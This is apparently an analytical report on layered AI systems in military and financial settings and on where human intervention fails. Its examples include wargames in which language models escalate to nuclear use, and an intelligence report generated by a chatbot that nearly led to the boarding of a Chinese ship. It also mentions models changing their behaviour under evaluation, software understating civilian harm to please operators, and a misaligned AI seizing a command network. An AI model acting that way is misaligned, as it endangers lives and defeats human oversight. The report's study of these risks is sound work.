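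Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change. Even so, an army that tested such a model only without deadlines might wrongly conclude that it was restrained. Fujimoto and Benz warn that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will escalate catastrophically in military use.

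In Payne's simulation, each nuclear-level move also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident. Over ten such moves, the chance of at least one accident would be between 40 and 80 percent. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 reached it by accident after choosing a final warning in one game and strikes "strictly limited to military targets" in the other. The final warning was one step below all-out war, so any accident at that point would have been irreversible. In both games, a supervisor who waited for the model to choose all-out war before intervening would have been too late.

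### What the rules reward

Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the game's rules help explain it. The side that made the more severe move gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Nuclear strikes at the deadline won two games. If the models chose moves to gain territory, as their written reasoning suggests, they had good reason to escalate.

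League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much more restraint with different rules. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. At first the players set their own aims, and they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. When the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When the analysts then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

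League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause escalation more than the models' dispositions do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which they think contains a great deal about coercion and relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson admit they cannot settle the matter with three versions and a few runs of each. They also cannot say whether the free choice of moves or the absence of set goals explains why their first results differed from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only those two features.

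The rules of a game cannot fully explain how the models behaved, since Payne's three models behaved differently under the same rules. If goals turn out to matter most, nested systems have a particular problem, because an orchestrator works by giving other agents explicit goals. For example, a government may want to settle a border dispute and avoid war, but an agent three layers down may be told only to settle the dispute. That agent would be in the same position as League and Dawson's third player. None of these games tested what happens to a goal as it passes down a chain of agents.

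### Fiction, recitation and human players

A model may treat a crisis as a story. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation, though naming the nations after colours was a strong hint. A model might escalate for drama if it took the crisis for fiction, or be unusually careful if it suspected a safety test. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) includes changes in behaviour under evaluation among the warning signs that researchers have already observed.

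Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. Running such a game a thousand times would produce a precise but useless estimate of how likely the invasion was. This tendency limits what the nuclear games can show about a future crisis, which may have no close precedent in the training text.

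Another objection is that people escalate too. League and Dawson point out that wargames push human players towards action more than real life does. Payne's tournament had no human players, so nobody knows in how many of its 21 games people would have escalated as far. Real crises are also a poor baseline, because there have been few and none between great powers has led to nuclear use.

The best comparison of human and machine players is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 107 national security experts and players simulated by language models faced the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Rivera and colleagues cite research from before the current models in which wargames with heavy computer automation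 were more likely to reach nuclear use. These findings are some evidence of a real difference between human and machine play, although not every nuclear strike in a game should be treated as a machine failing.

More recent tests cover a wider range of choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, where a model's advice could matter long before any crisis.

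### Staffs with an AI adviser

At the US Army War College in July 2025, people played and an AI system only advised them. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, which the players realised only after thirty minutes of play. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

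The team eventually intervened, but it took half an hour to notice that it needed to. It had anchored on the machine's plan, an effect that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore want planners to think about a problem before they give it to an AI system.

In another exercise that month, army strategists in training proposed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had kept the ability to disagree with it. The lead facilitator noticed that both the students and the model had left out Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about the unprecedented. One omission by one model is far too little to support that conclusion, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. Wilcox and Metcalf do describe their evidence as anecdotal.

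Their article opens with a fictional scene of what they fear. One AI system reports a drone swarm over the Baltics, a second adds another threat over the Black Sea, and a third drafts strike orders without being asked. An officer has sixty seconds to authorise fire, and jamming prevents her from checking with the unit on the ground. The scene resembles a nested system much more closely than their exercises did, in which teams had a single adviser and no countdown.

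| Game | Size | Choices | Escalation | Could people intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | One wargame with human players | Use of forces, including how much autonomy to allow | Machine speed caused some unintentionally | Players controlled the autonomy settings |
| Rivera and colleagues | 150 runs, eight AI nations in each | 27 actions | Three of five models used nuclear weapons | No |
| Payne | 21 games between two AI leaders | 30 options | 20 games reached the tactical nuclear level or higher | No |
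| League and Dawson | Three versions, a few runs of each | Free description of moves | Nuclear use after one side received a set goal | AI players made the moves |
| Wilcox and Metcalf | Two exercises with human teams | Plans and policy proposals | Students were less aggressive than the AI | Yes, and both teams departed from its advice |

### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, a US defence analyst who wrote *Army of None* (2018), is closely associated with the idea of a "flash war". In this scenario, two countries automate part of their forces because the faster side has an advantage. One system malfunctions or misreads a patrol, and the other side's system responds within seconds. Each then treats the other's response as a new attack. By the time leaders understand what is happening, the fighting has gone too far for them to call it off. The name echoes the stock market's "flash crash"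 of 2010, but exchanges can halt trading for everyone, while opposing armies have no shared mechanism for stopping both sides.

The argument for a flash war depends on machines that are fast and also tend to answer a move with a stronger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reply takes five seconds and leaders need ten minutes to understand the exchange and stop it. The machines can make 120 moves in that time. If each move is 10 percent stronger than the one before, the last will be more than 80,000 times as strong as the first. If each is 10 percent weaker, the exchange will die out without human intervention, even though the replies are just as fast.

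RAND's game supports the argument's point about speed, since fast systems produced escalation that their human commanders did not want. Payne's game supports the point about stronger replies, because most nuclear-level moves did not make the opponent back down and neither side could recognise the other's accidents. The first two versions of League and Dawson's game are evidence against the argument, because the players repeatedly found ways out. How machines reply evidently depends on their instructions, which people can change in advance.

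The language-model games did not test whether leaders could act quickly enough to stop automated forces. Players moved in turns, however quickly the software ran, and each turn in the game by Rivera and colleagues represented a day, which would have given a real government time to step in. To test this, designers would have to give human leaders a working off switch, run the automated forces in real time and record how often the leaders used the switch before the fighting passed a set limit.

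Leaders may also deliberately reduce their own ability to intervene. RAND's players used autonomy settings to signal resolve, and Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when automation reduces human control over them. A government could therefore give up some control to frighten a rival, then need it back after an accident. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a way to study how a rival might respond. In early 2023, the Washington think tank ran randomised crisis games that varied what experienced players knew about another great power's use of AI.

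### Rehearsing a loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulated crisis in which a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of its system. In April 2025, participants at a symposium in Washington played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about the laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. They could propose any response, and argued about how to verify the reports, contain the problem and stay within the law. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

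The institute ran two exercises that included elements of a loss of control, and Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors conclude that they revealed a real gap in knowledge about its consequences. The exercises are weak evidence of how large that gap is, because the institute had set out to test whether policymakers lacked this knowledge, and almost anyone would look unprepared in a scenario built from incomplete and shifting information. They are better evidence of what would take up time, since participants had to work out whether the report about the system was true before anyone could decide whether to shut it down.

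Senior officials have since played cabinet members in similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials. Their responses are more informative than those of symposium guests because some of them might have to advise a real cabinet. Organisers could roughly estimate how much warning a government needs by timing how long each group takes to agree on an order to stop a system.

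## Military systems in use

Armed forces already use layered AI in war, but outsiders can rarely tell how many layers a system has. Governments keep the designs secret, so most public evidence comes from official announcements, suppliers' advertising and reports based on anonymous sources. This evidence can establish that a system exists or that a strike went wrong, but it seldom shows what the software contributed, because only an official investigator can get the necessary logs and interviews.

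### What is fielded, tested and planned

The best-known system in use is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone footage automatically. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled a barrage against 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. According to *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways), Maven reportedly includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. If so, it is probably a nested system, in which a language model works with the output of other AI tools. It is unclear which models Maven uses now, because the US government ordered federal agencies in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models.

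Language models have spread well beyond Maven. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 aims to give leading models to three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which summarises reporting by CNN. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, gained 1.5 million users in six months (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). Officials told CNN that AI tools and safety standards vary across the government. Staff can therefore create a nested system by accident, for instance when one office's chatbot analyses intelligence and another's summarises the resulting report.

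The January strategy also announced the "Agent Network", a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". This is the clearest official plan for a nested system that would run from a general's intentions to a strike, though the strategy refers to development and experiments rather than a finished product. Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for orchestrators that would let people command uncrewed vehicles in plain language. Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that agents built on language models are the obvious way to do this, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got.

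| Status in late 2026 | System | Role | Evidence of nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | Maven Smart System | Combines intelligence and recommends targets | Reportedly contains a language model |
| In use | GenAI.mil | General AI tools for staff | No known design for it, but staff can chain outputs themselves |
| Recently moved from prototype to fleet | Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship | Tracks submarines under sparse remote supervision | Not known |
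| On the market | Anduril's Lattice | Fuses sensor data, recommends actions, assigns tasks to drones and weapons | Several automated functions in a row; no public evidence of a language-model agent in charge |
| Tested in May 2026 | The Air Force's three linked planning tools | Identify objects, match forces to them, draft plans | Three AI tools in sequence |
| Emerging | Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Drones that accompany a crewed jet | One crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous ones |
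| Planned | Agent Network | Agents for battle management | Part of the design |

Headquarters for such systems are also at an early stage. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command around the start of October 2026, and that two months later the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to establish it in an internal memo. On the public evidence, the US armed forces have fielded pipelines and chatbots, but orchestrators that direct other agents in combat are still only planned.

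### Friendly fire from air defences

Older automated systems show how human intervention can fail when time is short. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of a US Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had roughly a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the software's definition of such a missile was too broad for the weapons Iraq had, that the battery lacked a link to the wider air picture, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew noticed the aircraft but could not identify it correctly because the information they had was consistent with a missile.

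Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer told the battery to ready its launchers in case the missile proved real. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers made it fire, which the officer had not intended. The failure therefore came at the step of acting. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so both cases concern automation in general rather than modern AI.

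In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet near the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link had failed for about three hours that evening, and that people wrongly believed the link and the identification equipment were working. Two returning jets appeared as "unknown" instead of friendly. The carrier group's lawyer then saw friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown an enemy missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Despite these warnings, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the investigation that Air Force Times quotes.

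### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender early in the Gaza war to mark people as suspected militants. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly sent an alert when a marked man entered his home. Together they formed a short pipeline that ended with an officer's approval. According to Keating's summary of the reporting, staff often served as a "rubber stamp", although Lavender made errors as much as 10 percent of the time.

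Lavender's list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at its peak. If a tenth were wrong, 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. At twenty seconds a name, the time one officer described, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Officers reportedly used those seconds to confirm that the target was male, which could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a wrongly chosen man.

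With Lavender, intervention failed at the step of understanding. The Israeli army set its own pace, so it chose the conditions that caused the failure. The army disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence. Nobody outside the army knows how many strikes relied on Lavender's mark alone, or how often officers rejected one.

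### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, revealed a near miss. That spring, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report warned US forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was linked to nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out through military channels. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel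 were preparing to board the ship, and two others said aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely, learned that AI had helped produce the report, and called off the operation.

All five steps of intervention worked in this case, but only just. The second use of AI made the error harder to notice because readers saw a chatbot's guess in the same format as an established finding. The slow pace of the operation probably helped, since a ship takes hours or days to reach port and a boarding party can turn back. This gave the officials more time to intervene than a Patriot crew has.

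Much about the incident remains unknown, including the real cargo, the name of the chatbot and whether it was a commercial product. The accounts also differ on who found the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credits "officials", while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. The error might also have happened without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who failed to brief colleagues on their doubts. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

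### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. *The New York Times* reported in March 2026 that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault. Keating writes that outdated data in the system was the likely cause, and that questions remain about Maven's role. Public reports do not establish whether any AI model selected the building or whether Maven only carried forward an old entry from a human-made list.

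The distinction matters because people have made this mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA identified the wrong building using outdated maps. Software like Maven increases the volume of targets. Every stage after the outdated entry could work perfectly and still pass it on for a strike along with hundreds of valid ones, and a reviewer would have no reason to single it out. If the reported cause is right, intervention failed at the first step because no one noticed the error.

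Although a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, 21 people could check them all in an eight-hour shift if each check took ten minutes. An attacker also chooses when to begin, and so can finish the checks before launching the first missile. The number of targets therefore does not excuse the error by itself, though a ten-minute check would have helped only if it included a recent image of the site.

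Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This should help where newer information exists and the software can access it. A rule in ordinary code that blocked any target without a recent image would be more dependable, because it would not depend on the system detecting that its data might be wrong.

### Davidovic's argument about initiative and interpretation

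In the systems described so far, people mostly decided what data to collect and what to do with it. Davidovic, an ethicist at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that agents built on language models would take over both decisions. The argument is about agents that fuse data or manage a battle where lives are at stake. Davidovic does not rule out that other military agents could remain under human control.

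Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful. They decide for themselves when to gather more data and when to ask a person. They interpret messy evidence and loosely worded orders. They break a goal into smaller goals and reorder them as events change, and they remember earlier missions. For example, an agent might recall that tree shade altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle on an earlier mission, and so accept a lower level of confidence, or send another sensor, without consulting the operator. An observer might then be unable to tell whether the agent had made a mistake or had information the observer lacked.

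The argument is that human judgement, which nearly every proposal for governing military AI requires in some form, must at least be part of an ordinary explanation of why a particular strike happened. Why forces hit one target rather than another depends largely on how the data was fused and analysed. If an AI agent did this work, its choices explain the outcome, rather than the person's, so on this argument requiring a person to sign at the end is "window dressing".

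Davidovic illustrates this with a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect owned the kind of gun used in the crime and was seen nearby, but leaves out video that supports an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. The officer's selection of evidence would explain the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent that rewrites its sub-goals and draws on its memory can end up so far from those people's intentions that they no longer explain what it did. The second is that supervisors could monitor the agent as it runs. Davidovic replies that the agent processes so much that they would need another AI system to monitor it, and they would then be judging whether that system works rather than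 whether the vehicle is a launcher. The third is that a person still approves each strike, which the case of the prosecutor is meant to answer.

That comparison also reveals a weakness, because the police officer is human. Commanders have always relied on staff who select what to show them, and few people would say that this removes human judgement from war. The agent replaces the analyst's judgement, not the commander's. The loss is still serious, because a commander can question an analyst and a court can punish an officer who hides an alibi, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

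The case of the Chinese ship counts against the claim that later judgement has almost no effect. People stopped the operation even though AI had interpreted the evidence and written the report. They could do so because they had time and could examine the intelligence behind the report. Davidovic's conclusion is much more convincing where reviewers see only an agent's summary, or where there is too much original material to check.

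The claim about initiative is also too strong. Davidovic argues that even if programmers write explicit rules for when an agent must consult a person, a language model will have to interpret them. That is true of rules in the agent's instructions, but ordinary code in the harness can enforce a rule without interpretation, for example by blocking a target from being passed on until two separate sensors have detected it. Davidovic's own recommendations include components that work this way.

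Researchers could partly measure how far judgement has moved from officers to AI agents by having two agents summarise the same raw evidence under different selection rules, then showing the summaries to comparable groups of officers. If the groups' decisions differed in line with the summaries, the agents' selection of evidence would be the main influence on the outcome. If both groups went back to the evidence and reached the same decision, the officers' own judgement would still be shaping it.

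Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and recommends new testing methods, stronger technical safeguards and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Davidovic also wants governments to stop treating nominal approval as a way to reduce risk. This advice is sound if the better safeguards come first, because an army that dropped nominal approval without them would lose the slim chance that someone might refuse.

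### Software that escapes the rules for weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Nichols points out that it expressly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of attention to decision-support systems to a "flawed presumption" that such software preserves human judgement because it only shapes the use of force and does not carry it out.

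The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify and prioritise possible targets for their operator. The directive applies if engineers build that function into a missile launcher, but the same function counts as decision support if it runs on a server and sends its results to the launcher's crew. Most of the software in a nested system may therefore fall outside the directive, even when the last component is a weapon it covers.

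Weapons must pass strict tests, but decision-support software can fall outside that requirement. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* quotes the standard, which requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software and realistic trials. Congress has also ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models. Whatever software commanders use, the law still requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions. But these duties apply to the strike, and by then the software has already ranked the options.

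Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways a decision-support system could go wrong without any component breaking. It might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, or understate civilian harm because operators seem to want a low number. An enemy might feed it false sensor data. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with leading models, which makes them plausible in military software but does not show that they have occurred there.

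Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover these systems. One named person would be accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets, and operators would carefully review every target at each stage. If there were four stages and each review took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would occupy 83 people for an eight-hour shift. A large headquarters could manage that for a planned campaign, though probably not every day. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require software to keep a readable record of its reasoning. Such records help investigators, but *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that tracing an output back to its sources is not enough for military accountability.

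New rules may also do little if armies have reasons not to follow them. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, studied AI-enabled targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They conclude that oversight formally meets the requirement for a human in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias, political resistance to accountability and the systems' opacity undermine that oversight. Witnesses at the congressional hearing that Oliverio covered also warned that human approval may not be enough, and critics stressed that their concern extended beyond weapons that select their own targets.

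### Nuclear command

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once led Project Maven, welcomes the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. But he thinks it draws attention away from the harder problem of AI that shapes what leaders believe before they decide.

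Britain, France and the United States made an earlier, broader promise in a 2022 paper to the UN, which said they would keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. The paper did not mention AI, but the word "informing" would cover early warning. A draft of a US declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

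Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or its formal procedures for deciding on a launch, but considered indirect use "all but certain". The US Air Force alone has over 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. For example, a language model might summarise troop movements for a conventional headquarters, whose assessment then goes into a briefing for the president, and everyone at the briefing might be unaware that AI had contributed.

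Hidden links between early-warning systems are dangerous because they can make a false alarm look confirmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in ten million, and that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When its alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 0.1 percent, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to about 91 percent. But if both systems use the same AI model to interpret the same data, the second alarm may add no information. Leaders who thought the systems were independent could then put the chance of an attack at 91 percent when it was still about 0.1 percent.

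In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer's warning of American missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that he knew the system was new and had time to doubt it. It asks what he would have done if a modern AI system had given him dozens of confident alerts at once. Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, and a real first strike would have involved far more. Dozens of alerts from one faulty model would have removed that reason for doubt.

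A president who must decide whether to launch before incoming missiles land may have minutes, but in other crises leaders could have days or weeks, enough time to have people recheck the original evidence. In Payne's wargames, GPT-5.2 escalated far more often under a deadline, which gives some reason to worry that AI advice could be worst when leaders have the least time to question it.

Shanahan wants the United States to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. The Chinese ship incident suggests that this would help, since officials called off the boarding after they learned how the report had been produced. But disclosure could become less useful once nearly every report carries the same label, because readers could no longer use it to decide which reports to doubt. To remain useful, it would also have to identify the claims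 that came from AI and the evidence behind them.

### Single points of failure

Torges, too, uses nuclear weapons as a model in an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. The analysis examines what happens when AI replaces the people between a commander and the weapons. An order such as "Take and hold this island" passes down through officers who break it into smaller orders, until somebody steers a ship to particular coordinates. Anyone in this chain can question, delay or refuse a bad order.

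Replacing people with perfectly obedient machines would remove these checks layer by layer. In the emerging "loyal wingman" design, a pilot already directs a handful of drones, which replace human wingmen who could have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad goal, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and assigns the tasks itself. In the extreme case, one person commands an entirely automated force. A hacker, an insider planning a coup or a misaligned AI system that captured the top of the network would then control everything below it. Torges stresses that the risk rises well before that extreme, because it depends on how few points control a decisive share of the force.

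Torges takes three safeguards from nuclear command:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic codes authenticate them, and engineers harden the systems that carry them.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one point can reach, and avoids a weakness that all the points share.
- **Soundness of command** checks whether the order itself is acceptable. More than one person may have to approve it, or those lower down may refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

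Dividing a command system to contain attacks makes a breach more likely but limits the damage. A force with a single command system might have a 1 percent chance each year of losing it to an attacker. If the force is split equally among ten independent systems, each with the same 1 percent chance, the chance of losing at least one rises to almost 10 percent, but each loss gives the attacker only a tenth of the force. The average loss is unchanged, and a total loss becomes extremely unlikely. The split offers much less protection if all ten systems run the same AI model with the same hidden flaw.

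Authentication would not have prevented the failures described earlier. The false report about the Chinese ship came from a real analyst, and cryptography would have confirmed its origin. Only a check on soundness could have helped, and a second person looking at the same report might have approved it too. The safeguards therefore protect better against someone seizing a force than against a legitimate commander acting on bad information.

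Torges expects armies to adopt integrity and containment readily, because these protect the commander's control. Soundness is less likely to be adopted, because it constrains the commander, who usually has to agree to it. American nuclear practice supports this prediction, since two people must act together at several points but the president alone can order a launch. Nuclear states can accept the delay of a second approval for an order they hope never to give, but such delays would regularly hamper a drone unit that fights every day. Requiring a second approval only for orders that commit a large share of the force would make these delays less frequent.

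### The rules at the end of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of military AI. It orders an update of Directive 3000.09 and bars companies from disabling AI models that the armed forces have deployed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The ban removes a supplier's power to switch off a model, which it could use to stop an abuse that commanders refuse to stop. The same power would make the supplier a single point of failure, because it could cripple an army in the middle of a battle.

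The new directive is supposed to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, objects that tools cannot respect anything, because respect requires the ability to do otherwise. Nichols proposes treating AI agents as subordinates whose human commander is accountable for everything they do, starting with intelligence and cyber operations and excluding physical force. On Torges's analysis, faithful obedience also makes a captured command system disastrous, so rewriting the directive to require only obedience would leave out soundness.

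Definitions are another obstacle. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them. At the end of August, Nichols still described the rewrite as ordered by the memorandum, and the exclusions for cyber tools and non-weapons as in force.

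States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year. But all 128 parties must agree, and the effort failed on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*, attributes the failure to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States as well.

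The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also describes the agreement as minimal. The diplomats' draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but it covered only autonomous weapons. Even a binding version would probably not have affected Maven and Lavender, because a person formally approves the strike in both systems.

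## Civilian systems in use

Civilian failures leave a better public record than military ones, because regulators can demand trading logs, courts can make ministries hand over files, and software companies count what their users click. Most of the systems below are simpler than AI agents, and one does little more than division, but they failed in full-scale use, where they affected people and their money. This section starts with financial markets because machines there already act faster than anyone can respond.

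### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC (2010), reconstructs what happened.

At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once needed over five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and more cautious software.

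High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and from 2:41 began selling them again. The program's target was a share of volume, so it sold faster as all this trading raised the volume. Few of the trades came from anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds.

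At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms' trading software had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff had to work out whether the data was wrong or something terrible had happened that they had not heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market, leaving few real buyers or sellers, and some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and that evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

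As far as the report shows, each program did roughly what its owner had set it to do. The crash came from programs with different owners reacting to one another, and nobody was in charge of them all.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to different exchanges, much as an orchestrator divides a task. On 1 August 2012, the router made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

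Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and nobody tested the old code afterwards. In July 2012 Knight reused Power Peg's on-switch for a new feature. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no one else checked the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unintended holdings of $3.5 billion in shares and unintended short positions of $3.15 billion.

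Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. The account that held it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits and lagged when volume was high. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

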